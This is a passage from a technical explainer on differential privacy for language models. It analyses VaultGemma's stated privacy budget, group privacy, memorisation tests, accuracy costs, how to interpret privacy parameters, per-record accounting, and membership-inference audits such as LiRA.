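It repeats the calculation with P and Q swapped and reports the larger δ. This is slower than using the formula but fully accounts for rare outcomes with a very large loss, which matter a great deal when δ must be tiny.

### The budget of VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma 1B, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Each sequence is 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The stated budget is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence, where neighbouring datasets are identical except that one sequence is blanked out in one of them.

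An outsider can't fully check this figure. In *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben lists details that Google has not published, including the sampling probability q and the version of the accounting software. But the report puts the training data at 13 trillion tokens. If the run drew on all of them, there were about 12.7 billion sequences, and q was about 0.00004.

On that estimate, each sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches. A noise multiplier of 0.614 is low, so each step that uses a sequence gives it only a 1.6-GDP guarantee. If an observer knew which four steps used the sequence, the total μ would be about 3.3, which is weak protection. Nearly all of VaultGemma's guarantee therefore comes from the random sampling.

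The example also shows that the approximation can fail badly. With these numbers it gives μ ≈ 0.047, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.26 at Google's δ, while the accountant gives 2.0. A developer who relied on the formula would have overstated the protection about eightfold. The error arises because the central limit theorem assumes that every step leaks only a little, but here a sequence leaks nothing in most steps and a lot in a few.

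Poisson sampling also produces batches of varying size, but Google's chips need a fixed size, so the team filled small batches with blanks and cut down large ones. Chua and colleagues call this truncated Poisson sampling. Filling small batches is harmless, but removing Alice's record from an overfull batch lets another record in, so the sum can change by two gradients instead of one. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, describes the simple correction of adding e^ε η to δ, where η is the probability that any batch in the run overflows.

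We can estimate this correction for VaultGemma. The run used 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time in 64 rounds per update, so each update could hold at most 524,288 sequences. The expected batch is almost nine standard deviations below that limit. Over 100,000 steps, η is then around 10⁻¹³, and the correction adds less than 1% to δ.

### Sequences, documents and people

Google's guarantee covers a sequence, but Alice would want to know about everything in the data that concerns her. The training mixture could include a single document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. *VaultGemma* counts the repeated sequences as separate units. To cover all k sequences that contain someone's text, we have to use group privacy, which turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one unit into

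$$\varepsilon_k=k\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For VaultGemma this gives:

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

With seven copies, the bound allows the probability of a result to rise by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A membership test could therefore flag every member while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a million, without violating the bound. With 13 or more copies, δ exceeds 1 and the bound no longer limits the probability.

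*From One Query to Many* (2026), which discusses systems that retrieve documents for a language model, stresses that this is a worst case over all procedures with the same budget. It gives the example of a patient with twenty records under a document-level ε of 10. The patient's ε is at most 200, and with the δ of one published system, two documents are enough to raise δ above 2.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the usual bound for text that appears k times in the training data is too pessimistic under pure DP. At ε = 2, memorisation, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, can reach at most 0.76 for a single copy. For two copies, the usual bound is 0.96 and the exact one is 0.86. For seven copies, the exact bound is 0.9994, so the improvement has no practical value at that point. An analysis specific to DP-SGD should give a much lower bound, because seven copies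 seldom land in the same batch, but Google has not published one.

Google's software used *packing*, which joined short documents together and split long ones to fill sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens. A medical case report of 5,000 tokens would usually be spread over six sequences. If the mixture included it seven times, about 40 sequences would contain parts of it, far too many for the group bound. A short forum post might share one sequence with several other documents, and the guarantee would then cover all of them together.

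Packing also changes what the guarantee compares. Blanking out a sequence leaves every other sequence unchanged. But if Alice had never written her post, the software might have packed the text after it differently, which could have changed the boundaries of many later sequences. The guarantee applies only after packing, so it doesn't directly compare the actual model with a model trained in a world where she never posted.

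Going from documents to people is harder still, because web text has no reliable list of the people each page concerns. Alice may have written some of the pages that mention her, while a newspaper or a relative wrote others. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that protection per user would be better where data map clearly to users. Hospital notes map clearly to patients because each note carries a patient number. A hospital could therefore sample patients instead of sequences and clip each patient's combined gradient. The accountant's ε would then apply to each patient, regardless of how many notes the patient has.

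### Two tests of the same model

Two teams have tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training text. Both gave the model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50.

| | *VaultGemma* | Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Passages tested | about 1 million | 14,460 |
| Source | VaultGemma's training data | the Pile, a public text collection |
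| Selection | uniform across the different sources | at least five occurrences in the Pile |
| Exact reproduction | none detected | 7.6% |
| Non-private models | detectable in every earlier Gemma | 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B |

If Google's team found no cases at all, the true rate for passages sampled this way is probably below three in a million. Most such passages presumably occur once or a few times. For a passage in a single sequence, let p be the probability that a model trained without that sequence would produce the right continuation. Training on the sequence can raise this probability to at most e²p + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 50 tokens of ordinary prose, p is tiny, so the guarantee practically rules out reproduction. Diwan and colleagues object that language models almost never memorise text they have seen once, with or without DP. This weakens Google's result as evidence for DP, but the result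 still counts as evidence because the non-private Gemma models did reproduce some text in the same kind of test.

Diwan and colleagues chose passages for which the guarantee is weakest. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile, in documents that Google sampled seven times each, would be in 35 sequences. The group bound gives no meaningful protection for that many sequences, so reproducing the passage would not violate it.

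For a passage in seven sequences, the bound on the chance of reproduction is e¹⁴p + 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is very small if nobody could guess the text. If all 14,460 passages had been of that kind, we would expect fewer than one to be reproduced. Diwan and colleagues found about 1,100. If Google's guarantee holds, nearly all of the reproduced passages therefore appeared in more than seven sequences or were partly predictable. One was the second half of a SHA-1 hash. The model couldn't have predicted it, because a hash looks random, so the hash was probably in many sequences.

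For the other passages, the study can't separate the two explanations. Google's training data are not public, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that any passage was in them. They also ran no comparison with similar text known to be new to the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on Wikipedia. The language model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from its training data, against a false-positive floor of 1.8%, set by articles written after training. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Chance completions are thus rare at the length that Diwan and colleagues used, at least for encyclopaedia prose. However, Diwan and colleagues' benchmark keeps only passages that a model can generate from some prompt, which may favour formulaic text such as software licences.

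The comparison with non-private models is also weak because they differ from VaultGemma in size or training data. VaultGemma's rate was about 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size as VaultGemma, reached 10.7%, but Meta trained it on different data. DP probably explains part of the gap. With five attempts per passage instead of one, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%, so the relative difference stayed about the same.

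Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". In two cases, the answer contained details of a real person that they could verify online. They rightly describe this as only suggestive, because a common name at a large employer will sometimes match a real person by coincidence, and details on a public web page may have been in many training sequences.

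### The cost in accuracy

Google's report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
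| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Sinha and McKenna summarise this as a lag of roughly five years. That is slightly generous, because GPT-2 was six years old at the time and still scored higher on three of the six tests. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, VaultGemma did little better than guessing.

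The loss is largest for facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real article. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those by Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before the articles existed.

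Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since DP is meant to hide a fact that occurs in one sequence. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how often a fact must recur for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of them, even with 60 repetitions in each of 15 passes through the data. That threshold doesn't carry over to VaultGemma, because DP-SGD adds the same noise to a batch of any size, and a batch of half a million sequences dilutes that noise far more than the batches in a small experiment can. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than for training without DP.

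VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model pretrained entirely with DP. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, claims this only for the time of release, but Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Google's own follow-up, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), instead presents tools for *fine-tuning* existing Gemma models, which means training them further on a company's own data with DP.

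### What a stated budget may leave out

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an ordinary language model on patient notes at ε = 2 per patient. That budget covers Alice's notes, but not a blog post about her illness that may have been in the original training data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. If some of the notes had leaked onto the web before the original training, the stated ε would not hold for those notes either.

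Even when a developer uses DP from the first step of pretraining, the guarantee doesn't cover earlier decisions. VaultGemma uses the same tokeniser as Google's other models, which Google built without DP. A tokeniser splits text using a fixed list of words and word parts. The list is derived from a large body of text, so an entry for an unusual name would show that the name was common there. Google also filtered the data and weighted each source before training, and choosing data can leak information about the records.

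The same goes for the training settings. Google chose VaultGemma's size, batch size and number of training steps using *scaling laws*, which predict a model's error from such settings. To fit these laws, the team trained many smaller models, with seven runs for each configuration to find the best learning rate. If those runs used the same text as VaultGemma, the stated budget leaves out their effect, though that effect is surely tiny for any one sequence.

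A more serious problem arises when the program's sampling differs from the sampling assumed in the privacy accounting. Most training software shuffles the data and works through it in order, because that is faster than drawing each batch independently. Chua and colleagues report that developers commonly shuffle but calculate the budget as if they had used Poisson sampling, and prove that the true ε can then be substantially larger, especially when there is little noise. VaultGemma's team began with a simple loading method and switched to Poisson sampling to get the better guarantee. A reviewer should therefore ask how the program that produced the final model drew its batches, since the program may not match the description of the algorithm.

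The division in step 5 can cause a similar mismatch. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that standard analyses stop at the noisy sum, while real programs divide it by a batch size that may depend on the data. The amount of noise in the result then reveals information about the number of records. In small-scale audits of four implementations, the team measured more leakage than the standard analysis allows. Blanking out leaves both datasets with the same number of sequences, so it avoids the problem if the program divides by a fixed number. Dreben notes that Google has not stated which number VaultGemma's program divided by.

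Finally, the accountant's calculation assumes that nobody sees how many records are in each batch. That is reasonable when one company trains a model on its own computers. If several hospitals train a model together, the server that combines their contributions can count them in every round, and the calculation no longer applies. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) proposes adding a random number of empty contributions to each batch to hide the true count. In its experiments, the remaining privacy penalty was below 1% once the average number of empty contributions equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For VaultGemma's batch size of about half a million, that would be an average of about 720 empty contributions.

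## Turning a privacy budget into a statement about one person

A privacy budget limits how much P, the distribution of results with Alice's record, can differ from Q, the distribution without it. Alice would rather know how reliably someone could detect her record, what they could come to believe about it, and how much it could change a result. The definition of differential privacy implies a limit on each.

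### Detection, belief and effect

The definition of differential privacy limits a membership test's true positive rate to at most e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members finds at most 7.4% of members, however much computing power or outside knowledge the tester has. Applying the definition to the event "no flag" gives a second limit on the true positive rate, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which is the lower of the two when ε is large. Under μ-GDP, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), or 9.2% at μ = 1 and a 1% FPR.

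The limit on belief comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability p that Alice's record is in the data, and then sees the result. The result multiplies the odds by its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. Pure ε-DP caps that ratio at e^ε, so the new belief p′ satisfies

$$p' \le \frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1-p+p\,e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

At ε = 2, a 50% belief that Alice's record is in the data can rise to at most 88%, and a 1% belief to at most 6.9%. The second figure matters more when few people are in the data. Starting from 1%, even the strongest possible evidence that her record is there leaves the odds at more than thirteen to one against it.

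The formula also applies to beliefs about what her record contains if the observer knows all the other records and neighbouring datasets differ by *replacing* a record. Under the other definitions the exponent doubles, so with a budget of ε = 2, an observer's belief about her diagnosis could rise from 50% to up to 98%.

Gaussian noise sets no absolute limit on how sure an observer can become about whether Alice's record was used, because a very unusual result can be overwhelming evidence. Such results are rare. At μ = 1, if her record was used, an observer who starts out 50% sure of that becomes more than 88% sure in about 7% of runs, and more than 99% sure in about 2 runs in 100,000.

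The limit on effect concerns the average of any quantity h between 0 and 1, such as the risk that a model assigns to a patient. The average moves furthest when h is 1 if some event E happens and 0 otherwise, so the shift is at most P(E) − Q(E). The definition requires both P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) and 1 − Q(E) ≤ e^ε (1 − P(E)). The gap is widest when both hold with equality, which happens at Q(E) = 1/(e^ε + 1) and P(E) = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Therefore

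$$\big|\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_Q[h]\big| \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \;=\; \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

Under μ-GDP the corresponding limit is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

| Budget | Members found at 1% false positives | Belief of 50% rises to | Belief of 1% rises to | Largest shift in an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| ε = 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% | 0.46 |
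| ε = 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 6.9% | 0.76 |
| ε = 4 | 55% | 98% | 36% | 0.96 |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% | 0.999 |
| μ = 0.5 | 3.4% | no cap | no cap | 0.20 |
| μ = 1 | 9.2% | no cap | no cap | 0.38 |
| μ = 2 | 37% | no cap | no cap | 0.68 |

Two privacy budgets can't always be ranked by strictness. In the table, ε = 2 allows less detection than μ = 1 at 1% false positives, but it lets one person's records have twice the effect.

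The last column gives an upper limit on memorisation scores, since each score is a shift in the probability of a correct label. For any other output with a fixed range, multiplying the last column by the width of that range limits how far Alice's record can shift the expected output. A tighter limit is often available. In the earlier example of a G-formula estimate at μ = 1, the general limit allows a shift of 15 days in the expected result, but the sensitivity calculation lowers that limit to 0.4 days.

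The cap applies only if the quantity is bounded. Many attribution studies measure influence on a model's loss, which has no upper limit, so with any δ above zero, the average loss could in principle change by any amount unless the analyst clips the loss.

The cap also applies only to averages over the randomness of training. Suppose a procedure tosses a fair coin and publishes Alice's diagnosis (1 for positive, 0 for negative) if the coin lands heads, and the opposite digit if it lands tails. Both digits are equally likely whatever her diagnosis is, so ε = 0. But if an analyst holds the coin fixed and changes the diagnosis, the digit always changes. An influence score computed with the randomness of training held fixed, as in *MAGIC*, can therefore exceed the cap without contradicting the guarantee.

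### Why a single pair of numbers can mislead

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examine an image classifier that another team trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Those two numbers alone cannot rule out a test that finds more than 99.9% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. The full trade-off curve shows that no test can find more than 61% of members at that false positive rate.

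The gap arises because a pair (ε, δ) fixes only one point of the privacy guarantee. Many different procedures share that point, and a bound based on the pair must hold for the worst of them. Comparing two values of ε is also unsafe unless δ is the same. By Gomez and colleagues' conversion, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ protects better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31).

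VaultGemma is a more extreme case. Google's stated budget of ε = 2 per sequence allows an average to shift by 0.76. But we can estimate a much lower limit from the training settings, using the sampling probability q ≈ 0.00004 from the previous section. Over T steps with noise multiplier σ, the variance of the ratio P/Q, taken over results drawn from Q, is at most

$$(1+q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1))^T-1\approx 0.0022 .$$

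The largest shift in an average is at most half the square root of that, or about 0.02. By a similar argument, a test with a 1% false positive rate would find fewer than 1.5% of the sequences used in training, compared with the 7.4% that the stated ε and δ allow. The ε of 2 mostly reflects extremely rare results, which Google had to include because it chose a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. These tighter limits depend on an estimated q and, like the stated budget, cover a single sequence, not text that recurs across many sequences.

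Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ instead. They compute the whole trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and find the smallest μ whose curve G_μ lies nowhere above it. This μ is always a valid guarantee, unlike the central-limit formula, which can understate the risk. Readers can also compare μ across datasets. For the image classifier they give μ = 1.57, which matches the 61% ceiling. (The paper's summary table gives 1.3 for this run, which would imply 51%.) For the US Census Bureau's algorithm for protecting its decennial counts they find μ = 2.70, which means a test with a 1% false positive rate could find up to 65% of members.

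The ceilings also apply to other attacks. An attacker who would guess Alice's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time without seeing the release can guess it correctly at most 39% of the time after seeing a release with μ = 1.

A single μ does not fit every procedure well. Gomez and colleagues measure the fit by how far the curve for μ would have to move to match the true one. If that distance is below 0.01, μ overstates the best attack's advantage (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. Their rule of thumb is that DP-SGD fits this well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier was 0.614, well below 2, so its developers would do better to publish the whole curve.

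Converting a pure ε guarantee to μ can also weaken it. At ε = 2, the safe conversion is μ = 2.36, which raises the ceiling on a membership test's true positive rate from 7.4% to 51% at a 1% false positive rate. No valid μ can be derived from an (ε, δ) pair alone when δ is above zero, because some procedures that satisfy the pair do not satisfy any finite μ.

Official guidance in the United States is similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that re-identification will be impossible. In the public draft, Near and Darais (2023) regard ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases and describe the protection at larger values as less clear. However, even ε = 1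 allows an average to shift by 0.46.

Near and Darais advise anyone who converts a guarantee to (ε, δ) form to also publish the original parameters. In their example, the same guarantee converts to either ε = 1.45 at δ = 0.01 or ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. They also warn that a procedure can satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee and still fail completely with probability δ. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy δ = 10⁻⁵, but in a database of 300 million patients it would expose about 3,000 people. DP-SGD does not fail this way, but a reader can't tell that from ε and δ alone.

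The draft's most practical advice is that a reviewer should test the unit of privacy by writing down a possible harm as two hypotheses an adversary wants to tell apart, then checking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. Suppose, for example, the hypotheses are that Alice saw an oncologist once last year and that she did so thirty times. These datasets are neighbours if the guarantee is per patient, but if it is per hospital visit, they differ in 29 units and the stated ε does not apply.

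### A separate budget for each record

Standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes every record's gradient has the maximum length C at every step, but many gradients are shorter. If Alice's has length 0.1C, the noise is ten times larger relative to her contribution, and a step that uses her record at σ = 1 gives her 0.1-GDP instead of 1-GDP.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) use this observation to compute an ε for each record in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their program measures the length of every record's gradient, typically a few times per pass through the data. It uses the latest length to compute the record's privacy loss at each step, adds up the losses and converts the total to an ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The training does not change, so the worst-case guarantee still holds.

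The values vary widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they ranged from 1.0 to 7.8 with a median of 6.7, and about 35% of records were at the worst case. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, the median was 0.43 and about 3% of records reached the worst case. For predicting gender from photographs of faces, the values ranged from 0.1 to 4.5.

Records that the model fits badly tend to have the highest ε values, because their gradients stay large. The CIFAR-10 model recognised cats least accurately and cars most accurately, and the average ε was 44% higher for cats than for cars. In the gender task, accuracy was lowest for Asian faces and highest for Indian faces, and the average ε was 35% higher for Asian faces than for Indian faces. In a hospital model, patients with rare conditions would probably have the weakest protection for the same reason.

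Publishing a person's own value can leak information because the program computes it from that person's record. A value at the maximum suggests that the patient's record is unusual, and any value reveals that the patient was in the data. Yu and colleagues propose telling each value only to the person concerned, and prove that this does not weaken anyone else's privacy. A developer can also publish noisy summaries of the values. On CIFAR-10, releasing the average and several quantiles at an additional ε of 0.1 introduced an average error of about 1%.

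*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that the individual values come with a weaker guarantee than ordinary DP. Yu and colleagues take the sequence of intermediate models as given and ask how much each step reveals. But without Alice's record, the sequence would probably have been different, and so would the gradient lengths.

Thudi and colleagues instead repeat the training several times and bound the privacy loss from its expected value at each step. They also take into account that a record has less effect when many others produce similar gradients. For some records, the resulting ε was more than ten times lower than the standard ε. An ε of 0.2 for Alice's record, for example, would cap its memorisation score at 0.10.

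That figure would apply only when comparing this dataset with the same dataset without her record. If several patients with the same condition withdrew, her record would stand out more, and the developer would have to calculate her ε again. A per-record value is therefore useful evidence about a finished model, but a poor basis for promising patients a level of privacy before training.

### What a budget leaves open

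A privacy budget is an upper limit on how much one person's record can affect the results, so it can't show whether the record was used. A hospital may use Alice's record in every analysis and still guarantee ε = 0.1. A model trained with ε = 20 may have changed very little because of her record. Showing that her record had an effect, or had none, requires other evidence.

A privacy budget also doesn't prevent conclusions that an observer would have reached without the person's record, as in the earlier example of the smoker and the insurer. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with figures. Gertrude, a 65-year-old coffee drinker, has a $100,000 life insurance policy and pays $1,000 a year because her insurer puts her risk of dying within the year at 1%. A study she took no part in finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes, so the insurer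 raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000.

Nissim and colleagues calculate that if she does take part and the researchers publish with ε = 0.01, the estimate can rise to at most 2.02%, which would add another $20 to her premium. (If other participants' records are related to hers and the insurer doesn't know them, the strict limit on the added cost is about $40.) At ε = 2, the same calculation would allow a risk of 13% and a premium of about $13,100. The budget limits the cost of taking part, but not the $1,000 increase that the study causes whether or not she takes part.

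The same distinction underlies the dispute over whether DP assumes independent records. To see what worried critics such as Kifer and Machanavajjhala, suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients who carry a gene variant, with Laplace noise that gives ε = 0.5 per person. Alice and nine relatives are in the data, and either all ten carry the variant or none does. An observer who knows the status of every patient outside the family initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the family carries it.

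The two possibilities differ in ten records, so the published count can multiply the odds by up to e⁵, or 148. The observer's belief can rise to 60%, far above the 1.6% cap in the table above for ε = 0.5. An organisation would mislead Alice if it quoted her the 1.6% as a limit on what anyone could learn about her genes.

On the causal reading, the comparison is with what would happen if Alice withdrew. Nine relatives would remain in the data, and the observer's belief could still reach 48%. Her own record multiplies the odds by at most e^0.5, or 1.65, the limit set by the budget. The rest of the change in the odds comes from her relatives' records and the fact that families share genes. Tschantz and colleagues cite a distinction by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, between secrets *about* you and secrets *from* you. Alice's genetic status is a secret about her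 that her relatives' records can also reveal, and DP protects only what comes from her own record.

On this view, the smoker and the gene carrier are in the same position. Thousands of strangers' records each provide a little evidence about the smoker, while nine relatives' records each provide a lot about Alice. The causal reading doesn't resolve the critics' worry, because Alice may care about the 60% no matter whose records produced it. A hospital that wants to limit what the count reveals about the whole family can make the family the unit of privacy. For a family of ten, keeping ε at 0.5 would then require ten times as much noise.

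## Testing membership when inclusion in training can be randomised

A privacy budget is a claim about a training procedure, and the claim may be wrong. An auditor who has the developer's cooperation can test it with a simple experiment:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether a record goes into the training data.
2. Train the model.
3. Compute a score for the record from the finished model, such as the model's loss (its prediction error) on that record.
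4. Guess from the score how the coin landed.
5. Repeat with many records or many models, and count the right and wrong guesses.

Because a coin toss decides whose records are used in training, members and non-members differ only by chance. If the developer had picked the members, they might all come from one hospital, and a test could succeed just by recognising that hospital's style. Tests without randomisation often have this problem. One toss should cover the whole unit of privacy, so a single toss would decide whether all of Alice's notes are included.

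The experiment measures how much the finished model reveals about whether Alice's record was used in training to someone who can't check the training data, and whether that is more than the claimed ε allows. The auditor doesn't need the experiment to find out whether the record was used, because a cooperative developer can look that up.

### LiRA

The simplest test flags a record if the model's loss on it is low, since models usually do better on records they trained on. But a routine discharge note may have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a strange one may have a high loss even after training. The auditor needs to know what loss to expect on this particular record both with and without training on it.

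The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates this from *reference models*. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe how it works. The auditor trains many models of the same design as the target model, each on a random half of a pool of records, so about half of them train on Alice's record. The auditor then computes every reference model's loss on her record, fits one normal curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that didn't, and evaluates both curves at the target model's loss ℓ:

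$$\Lambda=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)} .$$

Suppose the loss on Alice's record averages 2.0 in reference models that trained on it and 2.3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 1.9, the likelihood ratio is about 6.5. A coin flip decided whether her record was included, so the odds started even and the ratio raises the probability that she is a member to 87%. For another record, with the same standard deviation but average losses of 1.5 in models that trained on it and 1.7 in the others, a loss of 1.9 would give a ratio of 0.22, which is evidence against membership.

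The same set of reference models works for every record in the pool, but each model requires a full training run. A rival method called RMIA can do better when there are only a few reference models. In one comparison by Hayes and colleagues, it was ahead with four and behind with 64.

Some records are much easier to detect than others. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, work out why for linear regression. With n records and p characteristics, training on a record lowers the expected squared error on it by approximately

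$$\frac{2\,r^2 h}{n-p},$$

where r is the distance between the record's outcome and the true regression line, and h measures how unusual its characteristics are. The most exposed patients are therefore both unusual and hard to predict. Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer of a neural network, which lets an auditor find the most exposed records from a single trained model.

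### How much LiRA detects in language models

Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a far larger scale than earlier studies. They trained more than 4,000 language models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from a public web collection. They report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

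For models that made one pass through an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters and the lowest from one with 489 million, but the AUC did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Each test used 128 reference models. Doubling that number in a separate experiment improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computation would not have helped much.

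Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. When the team trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. A hospital that fine-tunes a model with several passes through a small set of notes probably exposes its patients more than the single-pass results suggest.

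LiRA's most confident guesses were also unreliable. Half of the candidates were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring records. For many records, the outcome was close to random and could change with the order of the training data. Members were easier to detect if the model had seen them late in training, and often if they were long.

The team also checked whether the model could reproduce the 713 members the membership test had identified. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. Membership can therefore be detectable even when the model is unlikely to reproduce the text, so Google's failure to find reproduced text in its test of VaultGemma doesn't show that membership is undetectable.

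### What a flag means when members are rare

An AUC doesn't tell Alice what to conclude if a test flags her. That also depends on how common members are among the people tested, a proportion π. The share of flagged records that really are members, called the *precision*, is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

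Suppose a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, and a hospital applies it to 100,000 people, of whom 1% are members. It flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Only 50 of the 1,040 flagged people, or 4.8%, are members, so about 19 in 20 flags are wrong, even though a flag raises a person's probability of membership almost fivefold.

The same test would be much more informative for a Cosmos patient, because 77% of flags are correct if two in five patients are in the training data. If 1% of records were members, getting 95% of flags correct would require a true positive rate almost 1,900 times the false positive rate. The ratio was about 2.5 for LiRA's top 1,000 records in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, so about 2.4% of those records would have been members at 1% membership.

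In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations made LiRA look too strong. Many assumed that half of the candidates were members, and attacked models that were far more confident about their training data than about new data. Jebreel and colleagues trained 256 models for each of several setups and used each model in turn as the target. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. "Regularised" means they used common techniques against overfitting, and "pretrained" means they started from a model already trained on other images.

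| Training | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 1% membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 66.5% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 49.1% |

The changes that made membership harder to detect also made the models more accurate. The ratio of losses fell along with LiRA's success. Computing this ratio requires no reference models, so a developer can use it as a quick warning sign.

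For the precision column, Jebreel and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, meant to flag one non-member in 100,000. They set it from the reference models alone, as an outsider would have to. But each model had only about 25,000 non-members, so the intended rate amounts to a quarter of one image, and the threshold often didn't carry over to the target model.

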